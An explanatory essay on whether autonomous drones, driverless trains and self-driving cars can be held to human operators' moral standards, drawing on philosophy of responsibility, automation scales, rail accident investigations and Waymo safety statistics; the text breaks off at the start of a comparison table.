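# Can autonomous drones and driverless vehicles be held to the moral standards of human operators?

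## What it means to hold an operator to a moral standard

Machines now do some of the work of soldiers, train drivers and motorists, and in some places all of it. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone with no pilot killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, according to officers and drone experts interviewed for *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). On June 1, 2019, a driverless train in Yokohama left its terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring 17 of its 25 passengers (Japan Transport Safety Board, *Railway Accident Investigation Report*, 2021).

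If a pilot had aimed that drone, or a driver had started that train, people would ask whether the operator did what the rules required, why, and whether he or she was to blame. The answers would usually concern one person, who acted, had some reason for acting and has to answer for it. Once software does the work, they may concern different parties, or nobody. Anyone who asks whether such machines can live up to the moral standards of human operators is therefore asking three things:

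- whether the machine's conduct can meet the standard that applies to a human in the same job;
- whether that conduct has to come from the right reasons, or whether correct behaviour is enough;
- who is accountable when the conduct falls short.

A standard of conduct here means what an operator must do or avoid, such as driving carefully or attacking only military targets. Accountability means having to answer for an outcome and possibly facing blame, punishment or an order to pay damages. Whether an operator meets a standard, whether it has reasons for doing so, and who is accountable are largely separate questions. A train can keep to every speed limit though nothing in its equipment has a reason to do so, and a government may pay for deaths in an air strike for which no soldier deserves blame.

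### When a person deserves blame

Philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible for an act if the person acted freely enough (the control condition) and was suitably aware of what they were doing (the knowledge condition). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes each condition as necessary and the two together as sufficient.

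A person lacks control when locked in a cell, chained or held at gunpoint, examples that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* attributes to the philosopher Moritz Schlick. A bus driver who runs a red light because a hijacker is holding a pistol to his head has broken a traffic rule, but hardly anyone would blame him. The standard example of missing knowledge is John, who presses a wall button he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm.

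To be blameworthy, John would have to be aware of what he is doing and what may follow from it. He would also have to be aware that it is wrong, or at least that Mary will get hurt, which is what makes it wrong. Some philosophers add that he must believe he could do something else. But ignorance does not always excuse him. If he threw away the operating booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would trace the blame back to that earlier failure.

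Philosophers disagree about how far back blame can be traced. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that John, who threw away a booklet, is to blame for his resulting ignorance only if he was aware of doing wrong when he threw it away. This requirement would excuse a great many wrongdoers. Opponents give the example of a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves her food that makes her ill. The babysitter still seems blameworthy, even though she was not thinking of the allergy. The dispute bears on whether the engineers and commanders behind a machine are to blame for its harms, since they often fail in a similar way, by not thinking of a hazard or not running a test.

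Both conditions presuppose a moral agent, which is a being that can understand moral reasons, act on them and fairly be blamed. Normal adults qualify, but most philosophers exclude animals and very young children. A toddler who releases a handbrake can cause a crash without being morally responsible for it, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates causal from moral responsibility. Drones and trains can also cause deaths. The term "responsibility gap" refers to the claimed situation in which a machine does a wrong and no person can fairly be blamed.

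Blame also depends on a person's reasons. In his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", P. F. Strawson observed that people resent an injury far more when it comes from contempt or malice than when it is an accident. On his account, blame is a response to the quality of another person's will. If one motorist breaks a cyclist's leg after skidding on ice and another does so on purpose, the cyclist has grounds to resent only the second. If Strawson is right, people might fear or repair a machine with no will, but resenting it would be out of place.

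Schlick and the philosopher J. J. C. Smart instead saw blame as a means of changing what people do next, appropriate wherever it will have that effect. R. Jay Wallace objected that this leaves out the attitude central to blame, which is directed at an individual for a past wrong. Critics have also pointed out that the view could justify blaming someone plainly innocent if enough good came of it. The choice between these accounts matters for machines because engineers can change a machine's future behaviour without supposing that it deserves anything.

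### Blame, guilt, liability and explanation

Accountability takes other forms besides blame. Suppose a delivery driver reads a message on her phone and hits a cyclist. The cyclist's friends may blame her, which is a moral judgment and needs no court. A prosecutor may charge her with an offence, and must then prove what she did and, for most serious crimes, some fault such as intention or recklessness. The cyclist may also sue for compensation. In many legal systems the driver's employer has to pay even if it did nothing wrong, because civil liability assigns the cost of an injury and does not always require fault. The driver, the firm or a public investigator also owes the cyclist an explanation of what happened.

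Some countries give the last task to a body that has no part in the others. The Japan Transport Safety Board states in its report on the Yokohama train that it investigates to find causes and prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. One practical reason for keeping the tasks separate is that drivers who expect punishment have a motive to hide the errors that investigators most need to hear about. In *Placing blame on the driver alone will not lead to a culture*, a talk on railway safety, Izumi (2017) cited an official inquiry that traced an accident at the Japanese company JR West to the way the company managed its drivers and punished those who made mistakes, including strict penalties for missing or false reports.

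People may also demand more explanation from machines than from one another. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that this can be a double standard, because people sometimes cannot explain their own decisions as fully as they want automated decisions explained. Müller adds that researchers in "explainable AI" are not trying to build a machine that gives its reasons as a person would, which would require far more moral autonomy than people currently attribute to such systems. When a machine causes a death, then, the people who built, used or examined it have the duty to explain what happened.

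### Degrees of automation

Armed forces and engineers have no agreed boundary between "automated" and "autonomous". The British Ministry of Defence calls a system automated if it can carry out complicated tasks but cannot make complex decisions, and autonomous if it can choose a course of action without human oversight and control. A metro train that starts, stops and keeps its speed by fixed rules is automated in this sense. A drone whose software selects a target is closer to autonomous.

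Kramer connects the difference to how programmers build the software. A person writes every step of traditional software, while a machine-learning system derives its own rules from patterns in large amounts of data. This helps the system handle unforeseen situations, but it also means that nobody can fully predict what it will do. Neither kind is autonomous in the philosopher's sense of governing oneself by reasons. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the Zaporizhzhia drone to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool" trained to track specific objects.

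Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without further human intervention. This definition is close to the US Department of Defense's. Last-mile autonomy is more limited, because a person designates the target and software steers the drone through the final part of the attack.

Railways and carmakers use numbered scales to classify automation. *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from the British rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reproduces an international standard that grades train automation from 0 to 4, according to which tasks are done by staff and which by the system. The usual scale for cars runs from 0 to 5 and is set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering body SAE International.

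| Grade or level | What the machine does | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, grade 0 | Little or nothing | A driver runs the train on sight | A tram in street traffic |
| Train, grade 1 | Secures the route and keeps trains apart | A driver controls speed, brakes and doors | The Tyne and Wear Metro as first built |
| Train, grade 2 | Accelerates and brakes | A driver starts the train, closes the doors and watches the track | BART, in the San Francisco area |
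| Train, grade 3 | Drives and watches the track | An attendant on board deals with emergencies and often the doors | London's Docklands Light Railway |
| Train, grade 4 | Runs the train with no staff on board | Control-room staff help in emergencies | Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line |
| Car, level 0 | Warns or intervenes for a moment at most | A driver does all the driving | A car with lane-departure warnings |
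| Car, level 1 | Steers or controls speed | A driver does the rest | Adaptive cruise control |
| Car, level 2 | Steers and controls speed | A driver watches the road throughout | Tesla's Autopilot |
| Car, level 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions | A person stays ready to take over on request | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot |
| Car, level 4 | Does all the driving in set conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nobody has to take over | Waymo's driverless taxis |
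| Car, level 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nobody has to take over | None in public service |

Trains are well ahead of cars in automation because they run on guarded tracks. According to *Automated metros*, a page from the international public transport association UITP, 48 cities had at least one metro line at automation grade 4 by the end of 2020.

The scales describe who performs a task, which is not always who is responsible for it. Railway News' *The Ghost in the Machine* explains that at grade 2 the train accelerates and brakes automatically while a driver sits in the cab. Yet a table published by the Office of Rail and Road lists operations staff as responsible for acceleration and braking at that grade, with a note that technical systems may do the work. For road vehicles, the main boundary is between levels 2 and 3. The scale classes features up to level 2 as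 "driver support", and the person is still driving. From level 3 the system performs the complete driving task, although level 3 still relies on someone prepared to take over, whom Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* calls a fallback-ready user.

A separate set of terms, mostly military, describes a person's role in controlling the machine. A human is in the loop if the machine cannot act until a person approves each action. A pilot who finds a target on a screen and steers a radio-controlled attack drone into it is in the loop. A human is on the loop if the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A warship's crew is on the loop when it supervises the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that fires at incoming missiles too fast for anyone to approve each shot. A human is out of the loop if nobody takes part after starting the system. The drones that investigators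 recovered in Zaporizhzhia had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), so nobody could have called them back.

The US definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that an operator can override, so an autonomous weapon may or may not have a human on the loop. A human on the loop may still lack the time or information to intervene well.

### What the three human operators must do

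The soldier's standard comes from the law of war and consists of three duties. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if its expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to its expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take all feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a weapon that endangers fewer people, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Because proportionality depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, the number of deaths alone does not show whether a soldier complied.

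A train driver has a narrower job. Drivers obey signals and speed limits and follow set procedures for doors, departures and emergencies. The Office of Rail and Road mentions that they also notice track defects or severe weather and respond to how people behave, and it asks designers of unattended trains to find other ways of doing these things. Under its test for such a railway, the whole digital system must achieve an outcome at least as good as one with human drivers and signallers. This standard of conduct applies to the trains, track and control room as a system rather than to a single operator, and it does not consider reasons for acting.

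Motorists owe a duty of care to other road users, which roughly means driving as a reasonably careful and competent person would in the circumstances. Traffic rules specify part of this duty, and the rest requires judgment, as when a driver slows to well below the limit because children are playing near the kerb.

A railway speed limit shows that following a rule and deserving praise or blame are separate matters. Suppose a driver holds the train at the limit of 80 kilometres an hour according to the speedometer, but the speedometer has a hidden fault and the true speed is 95. He has broken the limit. He controlled the train but did not know its true speed, and if he made every check his job demands, his ignorance was not his fault. Now suppose the train had automatic train control with a working speed sensor. On Japan's bullet trains, grape Japan explains, this equipment brakes any train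 that exceeds the limit and eases the brakes once the speed has dropped. It would keep the rule the driver broke, but only by comparing two numbers, without understanding that the limit protects passengers, and nobody would praise it for taking care.

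## Accidents in driverless trains and who answered for them

Driverless trains have carried passengers for decades, and a few have crashed. Investigators can usually find out which part failed, because a train's control system follows rules that people wrote. They can then ask who designed, installed or inspected that part, and whether a driver would have done better.

### How an automated train decides

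Control equipment on an automated line first has to locate the trains. Engineers divide the track into sections and, on most conventional railways, pass a small electric signal through the rails of each one. A train's wheels and axles short-circuit this signal, so the receiver stops detecting it and registers the section as occupied. Yokohama's Seaside Line runs rubber-tyred trains on concrete, so it uses wire loops in the track to pick up signals from antennas on the front and rear cars. On newer systems, each train reports its position by radio, and a computer keeps a protected zone around it.

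The equipment then calculates a movement authority, which is permission to travel as far as a given point. On many lines the train receives it as a speed limit that falls to zero as the gap to the train ahead closes. Automatic train control supervises the train's speed against this limit, as it does on Japan's bullet trains. A separate driving unit starts the train, holds its speed and stops it at the platform. Engineers rely on the speed supervision for safety, so a fault in the driving unit should cause a delay rather than a crash.

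Railway engineers also plan for breakdowns by treating a lost signal as a signal to stop. A flat battery or a broken rail interrupts the current in a section just as a train does, so the receiver registers the section as occupied and the trains behind it stop, unnecessarily but safely.

Because all these rules are fixed, a designer could in principle list every combination of inputs and specify what the train must do in each case. Nobody can write such a list for software that learns to drive from data, as in many driverless cars. Even for a train, the list soon grows too long to check by hand, and it covers only the hazards somebody thought to include. But a designer who missed a hazard could still have found it, which matters in deciding whether ignorance is an excuse.

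### Two collisions with trains that the equipment had lost

At about 4:58 p.m. on June 22, 2009, a Washington Metrorail train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. The official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010). The moving train, number 112, was in automatic mode with an operator in the cab, which corresponds to grade 2 automation. Nine people aboard it died, including the operator, according to BTW Media.

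The NTSB traced the collision to the electronic modules that detected trains on that stretch of track, which were producing a stray oscillation that resembled the signal of an empty section. When train 214 entered, the receiver never lost its signal, so the equipment registered no train there. It therefore stopped sending speed commands to train 214, which halted under the fail-safe rule that a train must stop when its commands cease. Because the equipment kept sending speed commands to train 112 behind it, the rule did not stop that train.

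The operator in the cab applied the emergency brake but could not prevent the Fort Totten crash, because there was too little time to stop once the stopped train came into full view. This finding, from a copy of the NTSB's conclusions on a railway forum (*NTSB hearing on Ft Totten*), leaves little to blame the operator for.

The board criticised organisations, according to Railway Track & Structures' *NTSB cites track circuit failure and WMATA's lack of safety culture*. It faulted the transit authority, WMATA, for lacking a safety culture, and the authority's own board and a regional committee for weak oversight. WMATA had also kept an older type of carriage in service after an earlier accident had shown how poorly it withstood a crash, which added to the deaths. The most damaging finding was that, after two trains nearly collided at Rosslyn in 2005, a test was devised that would have exposed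 the Fort Totten fault, but WMATA never made it routine across the network. Unlike John, who mistook the treadmill button for a light switch, WMATA could not plead ignorance, because two near-collisions had warned it and it had the means of checking.

A similar accident with a less familiar cause happened at Singapore's Joo Koon station on November 15, 2017. A train on the East West Line, also at grade 2, hit the back of another standing at the platform. *Joo Koon Train Collision*, a page on the enthusiasts' site Land Transport Guru, gives 36 injuries in its text and 38 in its summary, including two to crew. The line was changing over to new signalling that keeps a "protective bubble" around each train, and the stationary train had lost its protection. In *LTA's explanation raises more questions than answers*, which goes through the regulator's findings, the politician Gerald Giam noted that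 the train had lost one bubble when it left the depot and a second when it passed a trackside device at Clementi, long before the collision.

In *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, Singapore's transport minister at the time relayed the explanation of the supplier, Thales. He said the bubble disappeared only if certain conditions occurred in a specific sequence, and Thales "had not anticipated such a scenario". Yet engineers reproduced the sequence in tests after the crash, so enough testing beforehand could have revealed it. The government evidently reached the same conclusion. In the later *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, Khaw blamed the complications of running old and new signalling together. He also said the regulator had invited Thales to set up a simulation laboratory in Singapore, where engineers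 could test the software before installing it.

### The train that left Yokohama backwards

The train that hit the buffers in Yokohama in 2019 was running at grade 4, with no staff on board. Two cables told its motor controller which way to go, and each could be live or dead. The Japan Transport Safety Board set out how the controller responded to each combination:

| F cable | R cable | Response of the motor controller |
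|---|---|---|
| Live | Dead | Drive outbound |
| Dead | Live | Drive inbound |
| Live | Live | Keep the train from moving |
| Dead | Dead | Keep the previous direction |

The error is in the bottom row, where a lost signal meant carrying on as before when it should have meant stopping. The written specification did not cover a command to accelerate arriving while both cables were dead.

About an hour before the accident, the F cable broke during an outbound trip. Vibration had rubbed it against a steel edge until the insulation wore through. The controller kept its previous direction, outbound, so the train completed the trip. It came back normally because the R cable was intact. At Shin-Sugita, the terminus, the train had to switch to outbound again, but neither cable carried a signal and the stored direction was still inbound, towards the buffers.

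Other equipment should have caught the error. The station computer checked the direction before sending the train off, but it read a different cable, which indicated outbound. The train had a detector for backward movement, but the detector needed a live F or R cable to establish which way was backwards. The dispatchers received no alarm before the train left at 20:14:57. It stayed within the speed limit of 40 kilometres an hour, but eight seconds later it struck the buffers at 25, and they were designed for no more than 10. Twelve of the 17 injured passengers were seriously hurt.

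When investigators asked who had been responsible for the design, the companies gave incompatible answers. The operator thought its contract made the vehicle manufacturer responsible for the entire train. The manufacturer thought each device's supplier was responsible for that device, including its safety. The manufacturer also believed that the controller used its stored direction only when braking. The controller's maker had designed it to use the stored direction for acceleration too, and assumed that another circuit would first check the cables. The manufacturer regarded the detector of backward movement as an important safeguard, but the firm that made the detector called it a subsidiary function.

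The operator and the manufacturer had held 32 design reviews, and there were 31 further meetings about the design, some with the device makers. Nobody had examined what would happen if the direction cables broke. The manufacturer had never designed a vehicle of this kind, and it told investigators that device makers had withheld some details as trade secrets. Every company said it had not imagined a train running backwards like this.

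That explains the accident but does less to excuse the companies. Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, convened a panel that checked other driverless lines for the same weakness. On those lines, according to MLIT's *「無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会」中間とりまとめ* (2019), a broken cable would have kept the train from moving. Six other operators already compared several readings of the direction and held the train if the readings differed. The hazard was therefore foreseeable in practice. There were people who could be held responsible, but the parties had never settled which of them had the duty to check for it. The public also had a financial stake, since the city owned 63.37 percent of the operator, according to the City of Yokohama's *金沢シーサイドラインの列車事故について【報告】* (2019).

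By contrast, a human train driver in the same city faced possible prosecution after an accident. On September 5, 2019, three months after the Seaside Line accident, his express train hit a truck that had stopped on the tracks, killing the truck's driver. Two years later, police referred the 30-year-old train driver to prosecutors for allegedly failing to apply the emergency brake immediately after a warning from an obstacle detector (The Japan Times, 2021). They also referred the dead truck driver.

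By then the safety board had found that the train driver's task was close to impossible. According to Jiji Press' *非常ブレーキ「1.8秒以内」 現場前の信号、反応「困難」* (2021), he had to apply the emergency brake within 1.8 seconds of first being able to make out the flashing signal. He used the ordinary brake after about four seconds. Poles beside the track may have hidden some of the flashes, and the railway's rules told drivers only to stop promptly, without saying which brake to use. The company later revised its rules for placing signals and its instructions to drivers. The referral was neither a charge nor a conviction, but the police could time one man's reactions and compare them with a rule. On the Seaside Line, the nearest equivalent was a gap in a specification, which several firms had read differently.

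### What a driver would have been expected to do in Taichung

In the Taiwanese city of Taichung, the danger was outside the train and in plain view. On May 10, 2023, workers on the 31st floor of a building beside an elevated metro line were taking apart a crane when part of it fell onto the track. A train drove into it, killing one passenger and injuring 15, according to Taiwan News (2024). The train drove itself but carried an attendant, the arrangement found at grade 3. The safety board's timeline, as given by Taipei Times (2024), covers 43 seconds:

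- 12:27:03: the crane's truss falls on the track;
- 12:27:29: the train leaves Feng-le Park station;
- 12:27:31: a security guard sees the truss and waves his arms to alert the attendant on the train;
- 12:27:46: the train hits the truss.

The crane lay on the track about 150 metres ahead of the platform, according to Taipei Times (2023). A driver would have had 26 seconds to notice it before departure. Looking along the line before setting off is a basic part of the job, and a driver who saw the crane would have stayed at the platform.

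A driver who missed it would have had another chance when the guard started waving, since on many railways waving violently near the track is a signal to stop. FTV News' *Transport board releases report on deadly Taichung MRT accident* (2024) gives the train's speed at impact as 43.7 kilometres an hour. At that speed it needed about 60 metres to stop, assuming its emergency brake slowed it by 1.2 metres per second every second, a plausible rate for a metro train. A driver with a clear view could probably have stopped in time by braking during the first half of the run.

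The people there could do much less. The guard had no emergency button on the platform, and the safety board thought one might have averted the crash. The attendant saw the obstacle after departure and radioed the control centre. She then had to find a key in her bag to open the cover over the manual controls, and she was still trying when the train hit the obstacle. The control centre had received 16 automatic warnings about the power supply within six seconds of the fall, but staff did not work out the cause in time.

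Measured against a driver's standard, the train fell short because it set off towards an object 150 metres away that a driver could have seen. The two-metre obstacle-detection bar at its front was no help at that distance. A driver who missed the object because he was reading his phone would have been careless, since he could have looked up. The train had no equipment that could detect an object that far away, so calling it careless would add nothing to a description of its design.

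For a supplier, the standard applies to the system's design. Many driverless lines rely on keeping people and objects off the track instead of detecting them from a distance. A firm that builds such a system to order can reasonably say it delivered what the customer asked for, but it should tell the customer which hazards the system does not protect against.

The driver's duty fits the operating company best because, by running trains without drivers, the company took on the task of deciding who or what would look ahead. The metro company's president, Chuang Ming-tsung, told the city council that the company's risk assessments had not considered an object "falling from the sky" (Taipei Times, 2023). He added that the track was supposed to be completely clear, and that Taipei's driverless line had not had an accident like this in 27 years.

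This is a weak excuse. The building site lay within a zone on either side of the metro where construction was restricted, according to the Control Yuan's *糾正案文*, a formal censure by Taiwan's government watchdog. The authorities had therefore recognised that building work could endanger the line. The company didn't need to predict a falling crane, only to expect that something might one day block the track, and to give the guard a button and the attendant a brake she could reach. Applying the British regulator's test, which compares a driverless railway with one that has human drivers, would have drawn attention to these arrangements.

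Several parties answered for the accident, though mostly for the crane. Prosecutors charged two workers with negligent homicide but found insufficient evidence against four companies involved in the construction. In February 2025, Taichung District Court convicted both men and sentenced them to 14 and 12 months, suspended for three years (*臺灣臺中地方法院刑事判決*). After arbitration, the developer, Highwealth, paid NT$224 million (about US$7 million) to the city government and the metro company. The metro company also fined the main building contractor NT$50,000, and Taichung High Administrative Court upheld the fine (*臺中高等行政法院判決*).

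The company that ran the train was thus among those receiving compensation. The watchdog, the Control Yuan, censured it for its own part in the accident. It found that the control-room displays were too small and that alarms appeared silently, in tiny lettering and with too little description. In its view, these long-standing defects deprived the company of its chance to respond. According to Focus Taiwan, the safety board blamed the accident mainly on improper operation of the crane and criticised the city and central governments for weak control of construction near metro lines. There is a good case for blaming the crane workers for the obstruction, but the court's sentences do not address the 26 seconds in which the train could have stayed at the platform.

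### Whether driverless lines are safer

A handful of accidents cannot show whether driverless trains are more dangerous than driven ones. A fair comparison would need accident rates, per kilometre or per passenger, from lines that are otherwise alike, and they seldom are. Driverless lines tend to be newer, closed to road traffic and fitted with platform-edge doors, all of which save lives whether or not a train has a driver. The truck that the express hit in Yokohama could hardly have strayed onto the Seaside Line, which runs on viaducts. Deaths are also so rare on modern metros that a single crash on the scale of Fort Totten could change which kind of line appears safer. Chuang's 27 years without a similar accident in Taipei are some evidence about the risk from objects on the track, but they do not show how a driven line there would have done.

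### Driverless trains and the runaway trolley

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen discussed driverless trains in *Moral Machines* (2009), a book on whether machines could make moral decisions. They began with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. They argued that driverless trains had already put machines in a position to make split-second decisions about life and death. As rail networks grew more complex, an automated system might have to determine where to send an out-of-control train. Ethics played no part in how trains were controlled at the time, and Wallach and Allen asked whether engineers should try to change that.

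A railway engineer could object that trains brake and do not choose whom to hit. A train cannot steer. A separate system controls the points that determine its route and locks them before the train receives permission to proceed, because points that moved under a train could derail it. For the trolley problem to arise, the equipment would also have to detect people on both tracks, count them and predict who would die.

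The accidents support the engineer's view. At Fort Totten the equipment had not detected the train ahead, and in Taichung nothing on the train could detect the crane in time. A flawless moral theory in the Yokohama train's computer would have made no difference, because the motors would still have turned the wrong way. The passengers needed a second check on the direction cables.

A more modest version of Wallach and Allen's example still holds, because people make decisions about life and death when they design a railway. On many metros, a train that catches fire in a tunnel is meant to continue to the next station, where passengers can get out more easily, even though stopping at once might be better in some fires. Hard braking shortens the distance to an obstacle but can throw standing passengers to the floor. Wallach and Allen used the term "operational morality" for machines whose moral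 significance lies entirely with their designers and users. The term describes these trains well, because an engineer decides how hard a train may brake with people standing in it, and the train applies that limit whoever is on board.

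## Driverless cars and the standard of the careful human driver

Much of a driverless car's software learns from examples. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, scan the surroundings many times a second. Neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training) pick out people and vehicles and predict where each will go next. A planning program then compares possible paths and selects one. Engineers write some rules by hand, such as stopping at a red light, but they do not specify how the car should respond to a child half hidden behind a parked van on a wet road.

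This leaves inspectors with fewer written rules to check. In Yokohama, investigators could identify the row of a table that sent the train towards the buffers. A neural network contains no such row, so developers run the car through simulated and real traffic and count how often it drives badly. Retraining the network to fix one failure can change how it responds in other situations, so developers have to repeat the tests. The tests produce a rate, such as injury crashes per million miles, and somebody has to decide what rate is good enough.

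### Four possible standards

The least demanding standard seriously discussed is that of the average driver. A driverless fleet meets it by crashing no more often than the drivers around it, some of whom are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

The careful and competent driver is a higher standard, and the Department for Transport points out that British law already uses it to judge human motorists. Someone whose driving falls below it commits the offence of careless driving. The best driver, perhaps a driving examiner on a good day, is a higher standard still. The most demanding standard is no avoidable harm, under which the car fails whenever it could have prevented an injury and did not.

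Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to draw up safety principles that aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer with these cars than without them. Under the Act, a car travels "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, so a rare offence would not keep it off the road.

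The principles are still a draft. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper of June 17, proposes the minimum standard the Act allows, one "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers. Under its ten principles, a car should, among other things, obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and stay within the conditions it was built for. The consultation ran until September 9, and the final statement should go to Parliament for approval in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

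The department decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British trials are too small to yield enough data, and police collision records are unreliable in some regions. Crash statistics would be available only after the minister had authorised the car. The draft therefore describes behaviour that examiners can test before authorisation. In six public workshops that the department commissioned, people also tended to describe careful driving by what a driver does, and rarely by statistics.

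Several respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for a machine that never gets tired or drunk. Industry respondents answered that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, a statement from the technology trade body, calls the proposed standard "genuinely demanding". The department adds that a higher standard would delay the introduction of cars that might save lives.

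That argument from delay is sound if the cars really are safer than the traffic they replace, because each year of waiting leaves more journeys to average drivers. But it does not account for who bears the remaining risk. A fleet could save many car passengers and still endanger more cyclists, so under the draft manufacturers should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne, two lawyers at the firm Stewarts, objected that under the draft cars need only "be considerate around" children and other people at high risk, which they found weaker than the standard it is meant to serve.

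The meaning of "careful and competent" is not settled. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering defining the careful and competent driver, for automated lane-keeping systems, as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Most British motorists would not meet that standard, so two countries could adopt the same phrase and set quite different requirements for cars.

### Germany's rule against choosing victims

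Germany's ethics commission on automated driving published its report in June 2017. Its second rule allows automated cars to be licensed only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, and it sets the complete prevention of harm as the goal.

For crashes that a car can no longer avoid, the commission's ninth rule forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, sex or physical or mental condition. It also forbids setting one victim off against another. Programming that reduces the number of injuries in general may be justifiable, but it must not sacrifice people who had no part in creating the risk. If a car must hit either an old man or a girl, the software must not choose the man because he is old. It may, however, slow the car earlier whenever it detects a child near the kerb, since this makes a crash less likely without choosing a victim.

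On this point the commission held machines to a different standard from people. It reasoned that a motorist who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully, but that a court might later find he was not to blame. A programmer would be making the decision months in advance, outside any emergency, for every car in the fleet and without knowing anything about the people involved. In 2021 Germany wrote the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics into its road traffic law.

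### One crash judged by each standard

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The car braked from about 17 miles an hour, and Waymo put its speed just before impact at about 6, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). The child reported minor injuries. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, said the child had run out from behind a double-parked car at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby.

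Waymo defended the taxi by citing a computer model in which a fully attentive human driver in the same situation hits the child at about 14 miles an hour. But the model starts that driver in the taxi's position and at the taxi's speed of 17 miles an hour. The comparison therefore covers how quickly each would brake, but not whether either should have been going that fast.

The taxi would probably not have touched the child if it had been going one or two miles an hour slower. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the distance in which the taxi slowed from 17 to 6 miles an hour would have been enough to stop a car doing about 16 (17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9). This estimate assumes steady braking and a child in the same place, and the reported speeds are rounded.

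| Standard | What the standard asks here | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | Would ordinary traffic have hit the child at least as hard? | Probably met, if Waymo's model is roughly right |
| Careful and competent driver | Was 17 miles an hour reasonable past double-parked cars at a school? | Disputable |
| Best driver | Would an expert have expected a child to run out, and slowed further? | Probably not met |
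| No avoidable harm | Could any safe action have prevented the injury? | Not met |

In Britain, the disputable verdict matters most. Under the Highway Code, motorists should drive slowly past parked vehicles because children may run out, and under the draft principles, cars should anticipate hazards. An investigator would want to know how early the car's sensors detected the children and the double-parked vehicles, and whether the car slowed in response. The NTSB, which examined the Fort Totten collision, opened an investigation.

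### How many miles would prove it

Road deaths, like deaths on metros, are so rare that proof takes a very long time. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out how long. Human drivers in the United States were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet were exactly as dangerous, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be

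e^(−*rn*), where *r* = 1.09 ÷ 100,000,000.

The chance that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would avoid any deaths shrinks as the miles add up. It falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3.0, which gives *n* of about 275 million miles. If a fleet drives this far without a death, statisticians say with 95% confidence that it is no more dangerous than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

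By the same method, a fleet with one death needs more miles, about 435 million, to reach the same confidence. If careful drivers caused half as many deaths per mile as average drivers, a fleet would need about 550 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than careful drivers.

Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, and it has since passed 275 million. This mileage does not by itself prove that the cars are safe, because they have been involved in fatal crashes, though not necessarily as the cause. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car.

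The human rate of fatal crashes also varies by place. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that, on surface streets, drivers in Memphis have fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston, and that a single national average overstates the risk in Boston about threefold. A fleet in Boston would therefore need roughly three times as many miles for a comparison with human drivers as the national average suggests. Waymo accepts that fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison. It also keeps updating its software, so the early miles were driven by a somewhat different system.

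### What the crash comparisons found

Injuries, airbag deployments and insurance claims are far more common than deaths, so researchers get answers sooner by counting them. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, is the newest comparison with human drivers to be accepted by a journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*. An earlier Waymo study in the same journal, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), separated the crashes into 11 types.

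*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. The researchers read the crash accounts that companies had filed with the federal regulator and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises work in which Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims.

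| Study | Driverless miles | Human comparison | Result for Waymo | Who carried it out |
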